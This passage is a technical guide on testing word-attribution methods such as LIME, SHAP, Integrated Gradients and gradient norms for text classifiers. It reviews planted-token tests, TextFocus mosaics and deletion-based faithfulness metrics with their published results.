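3. For PartitionExplainer, double `max_evals` in the same way. If `last_eval_count` stays well below the limit, the explainer has split the whole tree, and further calls will change nothing.
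4. For Integrated Gradients, divide the convergence delta by the change in output between the baseline and the text. Double the steps until the result is below 5% and the top words have stopped changing.
5. Use the largest number that any of the ten texts needed, and record it with the scores.

The whole search takes less than twice as many calls as its last run, because each earlier run is half the size of the next. But doubling the calls reduces random error by only about 30%, so two words with nearly equal scores may keep swapping places however long the search runs. Reporting them as tied is more honest than doubling again. If the whole list keeps changing, larger units such as sentences will help more than extra calls, because the user can often run the model on every combination of them.

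## Testing settings against texts whose decisive words are known

Settings that produce the same top words on every run can still produce the wrong ones. Checking whether the words are right requires knowing which words decide the prediction, and nobody knows this for an ordinary review. In the test mentioned earlier, Bastings and colleagues therefore planted the decisive words themselves.

### Planting a rule

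Anyone who can train a classifier can repeat the test:

1. Choose a rule that a model could learn from its data, such as "this token means positive".
2. Add the rule's tokens to the vocabulary. Bastings and colleagues used tokens such as "#0" and "#1", which occur nowhere in the original texts.
3. Copy some training texts at random, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the text itself says. In the original study, the copies made each dataset 20% larger.
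4. Train one model on the enlarged data and another of the same type on the original data.
5. Run both models on new texts that all contain planted tokens. The model trained on the enlarged data should be right nearly every time, and the other should do no better than chance. On ordinary texts, the two should be about equally accurate.
6. Score the planted texts with each attribution method and see where the planted tokens come in its ranking.

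The accuracy checks make the planted tokens a reliable answer key. The copies' labels don't depend on their content, so about half of the planted texts have a label that contradicts their content. A model can reach 100% on such texts only if the rule outweighs everything else in them. BERT's lowest accuracy on any planted test set was 99.7%, while the models trained on the original data scored 50%. Learning a rule lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

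Bastings and colleagues tested three rules.

| Rule | What fixes the label | Tokens to find |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1 | 1 |
| Token in context | the same, but only if a particular extra token is also present | 2 |
| Ordered pair | whichever of "#0" and "#1" comes first | 2 |

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. BERT models trained on film reviews, for instance, learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means nothing by itself. To stop a model from predicting the label from one planted token alone, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels.

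They planted each rule in three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences have about 20 tokens; IMDB, whose film reviews are about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. A single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, whereas a review's label depends on its overall sentiment. The models were BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word in both directions.

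Their main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens that reach the top of the ranking:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Here *D* is the set of planted texts and *k* is the number of tokens to find, so a method that always finds only one token of a pair scores 0.5. They also report the average rank, which is how far down the ranking a reader must go to find all the planted tokens.

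### Precision on BERT

The table gives the precision of the main settings. Here, Integrated Gradients explains the logit and uses 100 steps, while LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text. The names in the header refer to the three rules. For comparison, a random ranking finds at most about a tenth of the planted tokens on SST-2 and a hundredth on IMDB.

| Method and setting | SST-2 single | SST-2 context | SST-2 pair | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
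|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, [PAD] | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
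| LIME, [UNK] | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LIME, [MASK] | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Integrated Gradients depends heavily on the baseline. On IMDB's single tokens, changing it from [PAD] to [MASK] raises precision from 0.28 to 0.99. Padding does better than masks only on SST-2's single tokens, and even there it ranks the planted token further down when it misses, so the token's average rank is 4 with padding and 2 with masks. Bastings and colleagues don't explain why padding does so badly elsewhere. It may be because an untrained padding embedding can lie near some words by accident, as Enguehard objects, but they didn't test this.

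With the zero baseline, Integrated Gradients has the same precision, to two decimals, as gradient-times-input, which takes a single gradient at the text itself. BERT's design may explain this, though the paper doesn't discuss it. BERT adds a word vector to a position vector and rescales the sum to a standard size. If the path shrinks the whole sum towards zero, the rescaling undoes the shrinking, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers at every step and the extra gradients add no information. The convergence delta would then be large, so checking it would expose the problem. Software that shrinks only the word vector avoids the problem, which may be why Aghababaei and colleagues had good results with a zero baseline.

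Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 changed precision on BERT by no more than 0.02 when Integrated Gradients explained the logit. The extra steps helped only when it explained the probability with a mask baseline under the context rule, where precision on IMDB rose from 0.34 to 0.47. A probability often rises mostly over a short stretch of the path, so widely spaced points can miss the rise. Even with 1,000 steps, probabilities did worse than logits with a mask baseline in all nine columns.

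Using probabilities instead of logits made no real difference to the plain gradient, because it multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points, and the factor differs from point to point, so its ranking can change.

### LIME's copies and replacements

For the ordered pair on IMDB, LIME's precision with [UNK] was 0.44 with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. 100 copies, like Interpreto's default, are too few for a text of this length. The small gain beyond 1,000 suggests that the remaining errors come mainly from LIME's additive formula, which can't represent the interaction between the two tokens, rather than from sampling error.

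Precision also doesn't measure how far down the ranking a missed token is. For the context rule on IMDB, LIME with [UNK] has a precision of 0.77, but a reader has to go down 97 places on average to find both tokens. LIME displays ten words by default, so the missing token will often not appear.

[UNK], the token that stands for anything outside the vocabulary, was usually a better replacement than [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning never uses [MASK] but does train [UNK], which replaces unknown words and words that training drops at random. They didn't test either hypothesis. Most of the advantage comes from the context rule on SST-2, where precision is 0.88 with [UNK] and 0.62 with [MASK]. Over the other eight columns the average gap is only 0.025, which a different training run could erase. Deletion, LIME's default, comes last on average but is slightly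 ahead on IMDB.

### The plain gradient and the older model

The gradient norm, the simplest method, performed best on BERT. It computes one gradient at the text and scores each token by the length of its gradient vector. Its precision was between 0.87 and 1.00 in every case. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers in each vector instead, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative numbers cancel.

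The gradient norm, like any score based on a vector's length, is useful for finding the words that matter but not for dividing a prediction among them. Bastings and colleagues recommend it to anyone who suspects that a simple combination of tokens decides a BERT classifier's labels.

That advice doesn't carry over to their other model. The next table averages precision over the nine columns for both.

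| Method and setting | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, [PAD] | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients, [UNK] for the LSTM, [MASK] for BERT | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, [UNK], 3,000 copies | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The zero baseline is the best of these settings on the LSTM and one of the worst on BERT. The paper's hypothesis for the gradient norm is that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make gradients less noisy. LIME's average is nearly the same on both models, perhaps because LIME uses only their outputs. This consistency is a strong reason to use LIME on an untested model.

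### How far the results reach

Bastings and colleagues didn't test any form of SHAP, which is the largest gap for a reader choosing between these methods. Every figure also comes from one training run of one model, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. The rules are artificial, whereas real shortcuts are rarely perfect and usually consist of words that also have an ordinary meaning.

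Texts that already support the planted label don't explain the low scores. If a glowing review gets the token for "positive", removing the token might change nothing, and a low score for it would be correct. But Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the test on texts where the planted label always contradicted the original one.

The models are old, and no published study seems to have repeated the full protocol on a recent large language model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, still presents the original study as an important source of controlled ground truth.

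The closest later test uses GPT-2, a model from 2019. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, call the earlier planted tokens extreme cases and use actors' names instead. They edited two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive training texts and another's only in negative ones. With such names in 0.3% of the training texts, accuracy fell by 33 points on average when a review contained the name associated with the opposite sentiment. The classifier therefore relied strongly on the names, but it also used the rest of the review.

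They then took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the "negative" actor's name or a random name. A good method should give the actor's name a larger absolute score than the random name. LIME separated the two groups better than Integrated Gradients at every planting frequency. This agrees with the BERT results, but the paper doesn't name the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which matters for a model without a mask token. It also gives LIME's sample size as 3,000 in one place and 1,000 in another.

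The evidence for SHAP is only indirect. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) computed SHAP values for a BERT classifier on 100 Yelp reviews with planted words. On average, the planted words had larger values than other words, and the gap shrank as the link between word and label got weaker. This is encouraging, but an average doesn't show how often SHAP ranks the planted word first.

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use real words and reach a different ranking. They wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Most of their classifiers reached close to 99% accuracy, which is hardly possible without using the gendered words because the versions are otherwise nearly identical. They measured what share of the total score fell on those words. Integrated Gradients did best on every BERT model, followed by LIME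 and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP. Kernel SHAP was not among the top three, but they ran every method at its default settings, which for Kernel SHAP can mean far too few samples.

Share of the total and place in the ranking are different measures. A method that ranks "she" first but spreads small scores over twenty other words does well on precision and badly on share. Wilming and colleagues also describe their measure as a test of whether scores fall on words statistically linked to the label, rather than of faithfulness.

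### TextFocus

All these tests require training a special model. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) instead works with existing classifiers, by joining sentences of different classes into one text, called a mosaic. Half the sentences belong to the class to be explained and the rest to other classes, in random order, with [SEP] tokens between them. The mosaics include only sentences that the classifier labels correctly when shown alone. Evidence for the class should then lie in its own sentences, and evidence against it in the others.

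For each sentence, they add up the positive and the negative token scores separately and divide both by the sentence's length. Four totals over the mosaic follow from this. *TP* and *FN* are the positive and negative scores in sentences of the chosen class, and *FP* and *TN* are the positive and negative scores in the rest. The TextFocus score is the share that falls where it should:

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{|TP| + |TN|}{|TP| + |TN| + |FP| + |FN|}$$

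The paper prints the formula without the absolute values, but *TN* and *FN* are negative by definition, so the formula gives a share only when the absolute values are included.

Suppose a positive sentence of four tokens has scores of 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.2, and a negative sentence of five tokens has scores of 0.1, 0, −0.6, 0 and 0. For the class "positive", *TP* is 0.2, *FN* is −0.05, *FP* is 0.02 and *TN* is −0.12. The TextFocus score is 0.32/0.39, or 0.82. Randomly assigned scores would give about 0.5.

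Mariotti and colleagues compared six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for SST-2, IMDB and Emotion, a set of tweets sorted into six emotions. The SST-2 and Emotion mosaics had four sentences each. The IMDB mosaics had two reviews of under 256 tokens each, to stay within DistilBERT's length limit.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, [UNK] baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
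| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Averaged gradient, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

DeepLIFT is another method that passes contributions backwards through the network. Mariotti and colleagues call Integrated Gradients the best overall, which is fair for the average, although LIME leads on IMDB. They tried five special tokens as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, and it did quite well with all of them and best with [UNK]. To check the test itself, they ran Integrated Gradients on a model with random weights. The average on SST-2 fell from 0.91 to 0.51, as it should if the test responds to what the model has learned.

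The abstract also ranks Integrated Gradients first for computational requirements, but the paper gives no running times. The ranking is plausible, because although Mariotti and colleagues added steps until the completeness error was below 1%, Sanyal and Ren's figures suggest this should still take much less computation than LIME's default of 5,000 copies.

### Why the two tests disagree

LIME does well in both the planted-word test and TextFocus, while averaged gradients do badly in both. Integrated Gradients has mixed results. Even with its best baseline, it finds only about two-thirds of the planted tokens on BERT, but it puts about nine-tenths of its score on the right parts of the TextFocus mosaics.

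TextFocus is a much easier test, because a method only has to pick out the right sentence. A method that gave the whole score of "a dull and lifeless plot" to "plot" would get full marks for that sentence, while the planted-word test would count the same mistake as a complete miss.

Sentiment in a mosaic usually comes from several words that each add a little, and small errors on single words average out over a sentence. A planted rule instead makes the whole decision depend on one or two tokens, and in the two-token rules neither token has any effect alone. Scores that divide the output word by word handle this badly.

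Part of the gap may come from the baseline, because Bastings and colleagues didn't try [UNK] for BERT, and it was the best baseline in the mosaics. That can't explain the whole gap, since the other four tokens also did well in the mosaics. TextFocus also didn't test the gradient norm, which did best on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' tests. The gradient norm is unsigned, so it can't show evidence against a class, and TextFocus would score it near 0.5 however well it found the important words.

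The planted-word test has the more reliable ground truth, since the accuracy checks confirm that the model relies on the planted tokens. TextFocus relies on the assumption that a sentence labelled positive contains only positive evidence. If a mostly positive review includes a complaint, a faithful method would score lower for finding it, as Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge. TextFocus is still the more relevant test for a user who wants to know which passage mattered. The planted-word results should count for more if the user wants to know whether a particular name or word decided the label.

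### SHAP on joined texts

TextFocus included only Gradient SHAP, but Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) tested PartitionExplainer, SHAP's default for text, in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They joined sentences from human and ChatGPT answers, ran three detectors on the joined texts, and checked whether the top-scoring token came from a document of the class that the detector predicted. This was true for SHAP 69% of the time, for LIME 55% and for random scores 57%. They limited LIME to 1,000 copies, or 500 for the slowest detector, so that it would take about as long as SHAP.

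Schoenegger and colleagues also built pairs of texts with the same beginning. They cut words from the end of a document and had a language model write a new ending, repeating this until the detector's classification changed. Since only the ending differs, it must have caused the change. SHAP gave the new ending a higher average score than the shared beginning in 77% of cases, LIME in 59% and random scores in 50%.

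Both tests suit PartitionExplainer particularly well because, on texts of 50 to 150 words, its default call limit leaves many neighbouring words with the same score, which helps when the right answer is whole sentences. The results are good evidence that SHAP finds the right passage, but they are weaker evidence for its accuracy on individual words.

### Running the test on another classifier

A team with its own training data can run the planted-word test on the exact settings it plans to use. The following points, which mostly follow from how the tools split and sample text, prevent the likeliest mistakes:

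- **Planted strings:** Use letters only, such as "plantaa" and "plantbb", and add them to the tokeniser as whole tokens. LIME's default pattern would cut "#0" down to "0" and leave the "#" behind.
- **Rules:** Include at least one two-token rule. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input found every single token on IMDB but only 35% of the tokens under the context rule.
- **Accuracy checks:** If the model gets fewer than about 99% of the planted texts right, plant more training copies before scoring anything. Otherwise a low precision could be the model's fault.
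- **Number of texts:** With 200 planted texts and a precision near 0.7, the standard error for a single-token rule is about 0.03. A gap of 0.05 between two settings then means little.
- **Training runs:** Train at least three models with different random seeds, and prefer a setting that does well on all of them to one that wins once.
- **Comparisons:** Score a random ranking and the gradient norm alongside the chosen methods. Both take almost no time.

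The test takes a moderate amount of computing time. With 1,000 copies per text, LIME needs 200,000 model calls for 200 texts, which takes just under an hour at 17 milliseconds per call. Bastings and colleagues report that all their experiments took 35 hours on small TPU accelerators.

The test still evaluates settings on a sister model rather than the classifier in use, which may rely on subtler patterns than a planted token. A team that suspects a specific pattern should plant a similar one, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with names. If retraining is impossible, the team can run the replaced-ending test on the deployed classifier, though this can confirm only which part of the text mattered.

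## Tests that delete words, and what the comparisons found

The planted-word test requires retraining, so most published comparisons use ordinary classifiers and texts. They remove the words a method ranks highest and record how far the prediction falls. These deletion tests work on a classifier already in use and don't require knowing in advance which words matter, but their results conflict. On the same collection of film reviews, LIME came first in one study and below a random ranking in another.

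### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two most common measures as part of a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. If *r* is the set of top-ranked words in a text *x*, and $m(\cdot)_j$ is the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

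$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the probability is 0.40 without the top-ranked words and 0.80 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.10. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

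The two measures catch different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers output 0.50 by default. The first outputs 0.95 instead if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and the second does so only if a review contains both "not" and "bad".

| Words the classifier uses | Top two words in the ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" or "moving" | superb, film | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" or "moving" | superb, moving | 0.45 | 0 |
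| "not" and "bad" together | not, film | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "not" and "bad" together | not, bad | 0.45 | 0 |

Only comprehensiveness shows that a ranking has missed one of two words when either word is enough for the classifier's prediction, and only sufficiency shows it when the classifier needs both. A method can therefore look perfect on one measure and poor on the other even when the test is run correctly.

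The result also depends on how many words the test removes. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and call the average fall the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). In a 16-token sentence, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so a program that rounds down removes nothing at those two steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, instead remove one token at a time until none are left and average over every step. Enguehard removes only the top 20%. These figures are all called comprehensiveness, but they aren't comparable between papers.

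### LIME on the same film reviews in two studies

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with simple gradients, attention weights and random scores. Attention weights determine how much a model uses each token when it processes the others. The classifier was BERT with an LSTM on top, except on two datasets with very long texts. The next table gives results for the other five datasets, whose test sets range from 200 film reviews to 16,429 sentence pairs.

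| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Gradient | Random | Sufficiency: LIME | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.223 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
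| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.487 |

LIME beats the gradient in every row on both measures. On FEVER and CoS-E, the gradient's sufficiency is slightly worse than random scores'. LIME's negative sufficiency on MultiRC means the classifier was more confident with only LIME's top words than with the whole text. The benchmark also compares each ranking with the words that people marked, and on film reviews that comparison nearly reverses the order. Attention agrees best with people, at 0.417, followed by the gradient at 0.385, LIME at 0.280 and random scores at 0.259, although LIME did best on deletion.

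Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, reached a different result. They masked from 0% to 100% of each text's tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how well the classifier still predicted the correct labels. They then calculated the area under the resulting performance curve. Lower is better, because performance falls sooner when the ranking is good. The tests used 9,824 sentence pairs, 199 film reviews and 2,748 tweets, with five training runs for each type of model. These are the results for BERT.

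| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Shapley value sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient-times-input, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient-times-input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

The gradient norm beats LIME on all three tasks, as it did in the planted-word test on BERT. LIME does much better than random scores on the two sets of short texts but worse on film reviews. Shapley value sampling is about as good as random on sentence pairs, slightly better on tweets and much worse on film reviews.

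The choice between the norm and the mean of a token's vector has a larger effect than most choices of method. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the differences between values, but it is more likely that positive and negative values cancel out, as in the planted-word test. They didn't test Integrated Gradients, whose users normally sum the vector, which ranks tokens in the same order as the mean.

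LIME beats random scores in one study and loses to them in the other. Both studies used the same collection of film reviews, so the difference can't be due to the data. DeYoung and colleagues deleted at most half of the tokens and recorded the probability of the predicted class, while Atanasova and colleagues masked tokens until none were left and counted correct labels. The classifiers also differed. The one DeYoung and colleagues used included an LSTM, which let it process reviews longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens.

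The number of altered copies LIME samples may also affect its results, but neither study's description of its methods gives that number. The reviews average about 800 tokens, and with a few hundred copies, LIME's ranking of so many tokens would be mostly noise. That would fit LIME's better results on short texts in the second study, though it wouldn't explain why LIME did worse than random on the long ones.

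### One sentence and six measures

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) opens with an example in which two metrics rank the same four explanations differently. The example sentence is "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and the metrics are sufficiency and the share of tokens that the test has to remove before the predicted class changes.

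| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by tokens removed before the class changes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Removing one word at a time | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |

This example is a single sentence chosen to show the conflict, so it isn't evidence that Integrated Gradients is a safe second choice. The rest of the study tests quantitatively which measures can be trusted. It pairs an explanation from a real method with random scores for the same text and counts how often each measure rates the real one as better. The methods are word removal and Captum's implementations of LIME, gradients and Integrated Gradients. Each combination of model (BERT or a convolutional network) and dataset (film-review sentences, full IMDB reviews or news articles) has 8,000 pairs. The study doesn't include SHAP or report LIME's sample size or the number of steps for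 Integrated Gradients.

| Measure | Prefers the real explanation, BERT | Same, convolutional network | Model calls per IMDB review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as tokens are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% | 193 |
| Share of tokens removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 79 |
| Correlation as tokens are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 193 |
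| Whether removing the top token changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last measure does so badly because removing one token seldom changes the class, so most pairs tie, and a tie doesn't count as a preference. Counting tokens until the class changes can also fail. If the classifier gives an empty text the same class as the original, there may be no order of removal that changes the class.

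The study recommends comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they best distinguish real explanations from random ones and need few model calls. They seem to be the right choice among these six, but random scores still beat real explanations on comprehensiveness about a quarter of the time. That makes comprehensiveness unreliable for evaluating a single explanation, and it works better as an average over many texts.

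The 77% is uncertain because the study assumes that a real method is nearly always more faithful than random scores. The film-review results from Atanasova and colleagues suggest that this assumption can fail, in which case some of the apparent mistakes would be correct judgements. It is also much easier to distinguish LIME from random scores than from Integrated Gradients, and most users want the second comparison.

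### Five methods on five models

More recent evaluations cover larger models but don't settle the question. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, attention weights and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network. They used five encoder models, from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge, on film reviews and tweets. They conclude that LIME is the best overall. None of their four measures deletes words to check a ranking:

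- Human agreement compares the method's top words with those chosen by three machine-learning experts, for 100 texts from each dataset.
- Robustness is the average change in a word's score after a small change to the text, so lower is better.
- Consistency takes models trained with different random seeds and correlates the differences in their attention weights with the differences in their explanations.
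- Contrastivity is the divergence between the explanations for two classes.

The results for BERT-base on film reviews show the general pattern.

| Method | Human agreement | Robustness (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.698 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.723 |
| SHAP | 0.435 | 0.039 | 0.937 | 0.669 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.321 | 0.939 | 0.616 |
| Attention weights | 0.146 | 0.002 | 0.9999 | 0.117 |

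LIME leads SHAP and Integrated Gradients in every column, but each column is flawed as evidence of faithfulness. Human agreement measures plausibility. Consistency compares explanations with attention weights, so the attention method is compared with itself and gets an almost perfect score. Contrastivity uses a formula for probability distributions, but the paper doesn't explain how it turns positive and negative word scores into a distribution.

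The robustness formula uses the size of the scores, so a method can improve its result by producing smaller numbers. Dividing a method's scores by 100 would make it look 100 times more robust without changing how it ranks the words. LIME's scores are usually small fractions of a probability, and attention weights are small because they sum to 1 over the whole text. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the scores to a common range. It also doesn't report LIME's sample size, the version of SHAP or the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Without the baseline, readers can't tell whether Integrated Gradients did badly because of the method or because of a poor baseline.

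The overall ranking uses a composite score that averages the four measures after reversing robustness, but some of the printed composites don't match this formula. For Integrated Gradients on DeBERTa-xlarge and film reviews, the printed composite is 0.744, just above SHAP's 0.743. The paper's figures for the four measures average to 0.571, which puts Integrated Gradients far below SHAP.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) replaces Integrated Gradients with two other gradient methods, but its figures for LIME, SHAP, attention and relevance propagation are identical to those in its companion paper, so it doesn't add independent support.

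Measures of agreement with people can also conflict, even when they have the same name. Atanasova et al. and Mersha et al. both calculate a mean average precision for BERT-base on tweets from the same public competition. LIME scores higher than Shapley value sampling in the first study (0.745 against 0.716) but lower than SHAP in the second (0.469 against 0.573).

The first study counts a word as correct if people marked it at all. People marked about half of each tweet, so random scores reach 0.573. The second study counts a word only if it has the same rank in the method's list and the person's, so a method that finds all five of a person's words but swaps the last two gets 0.6 out of 1. The second study has no random scores for comparison, so its 0.469 could be good or bad.

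*DeepFaith* (2025) measures faithfulness to promote a new explanation method. It reports that the method beats all the others on IMDB reviews, with both an LSTM and a transformer, and matches the best of them on news articles. LIME's average rank over ten measures appears to be about 7 on the reviews and 4.5 on the news articles, so its rank varies with the texts even within one paper.

### A deletion test rewards similar deletions

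LIME, SHAP and occlusion (removing one word at a time) score words by running the classifier on altered texts. A deletion test that alters texts in the same way partly measures how closely the method resembles the test. Edin and colleagues list this among the main objections to deletion tests, along with unfamiliar inputs.

The objection is clearest for a hypothetical program that tries many orders of removal, keeps the one with the highest comprehensiveness, and presents it as an explanation. This explanation would score higher on comprehensiveness than those from LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients because it was chosen for that score. Whether it would also be the most faithful depends on whether faithfulness means anything more than a high score on this test.

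A method can look less faithful if the test uses a different replacement for words than the method does. Atanasova and colleagues used zero as the replacement in occlusion but mask tokens in the test. On BERT, occlusion scored 55.2 on sentence pairs, compared with 56.1 for random scores, and 69.0 on film reviews, compared with 49.3 (lower is better). The mismatch may explain part of this poor result, but they didn't repeat the test with matching replacements.

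Edin and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using the same mask token for LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the test. DecompX, which traces contributions through all the layers of a transformer and doesn't mask anything, was still the best method on long Yelp reviews. Using the same replacement as the test is an advantage, but evidently it isn't always enough to make a method the best.

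Part of a fall in probability may also occur because masked texts are unusual inputs for the classifier. Comparison with a random ranking helps correct for this because both rankings mask the same number of words. If the probability falls by 0.30 after masking the top ten words and by 0.25 after masking ten random words, only about 0.05 of the fall can be attributed to the ranking. The correction is imperfect because masking ten adjectives may not make a text as unusual as masking ten articles, or vice versa.

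These objections matter less when a filter has blocked a comment and its writer wants to know which words to take out. The fall in the "toxic" probability after deleting the top words shows this directly, and the number of deletions needed to change the decision may be even more useful. The test should delete words rather than mask them, because the writer will not post a comment full of mask tokens. A deletion test is harder to defend as a general measure of what the classifier used. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on surnames would learn more from inserting names into texts.

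### Why scores from different models aren't comparable

A high comprehensiveness score can come from a good explanation or from a model whose predictions fall easily when words are deleted. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four words. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1 for the full text. In a linear model the weights are the words' exact contributions, so the perfect explanation is known.

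For the first model, removing the words in order from largest weight to smallest produces falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For the second, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because that model relies mostly on one word.

Interactions between words also change the best possible score. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs at least one word of a pair with a model that needs both. The highest comprehensiveness any ranking can reach is 0.60 for the first model and 0.925 for the second.

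The same problem appears in real classifiers. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, the highest possible score averages around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can produce:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

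If the lowest value were 0 for both classifiers, a raw score of 0.25 would become 0.83 for the first and 0.31 for the second. In the linear examples, the scores of both perfect explanations become 1.

The rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues tested twelve models and eight attribution methods on 1,000 longer texts from each of four datasets and 400 from SST-2. They ranked the models, and the methods within each model, before and after rescaling, and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. For comprehensiveness, the correlation between model rankings was 0.93 on IMDB but only 0.25 on news articles. The rankings of methods within a model changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99.

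Raw scores are usually good enough for choosing between LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on one classifier, but not for claiming that one classifier is easier to explain than another, even if the two differ only in their random seed. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that compare raw scores across models, including one by Hase and colleagues that compares ordinary models with models trained on masked texts. Enguehard's comparisons of baselines and paths are safer because each uses a single model.

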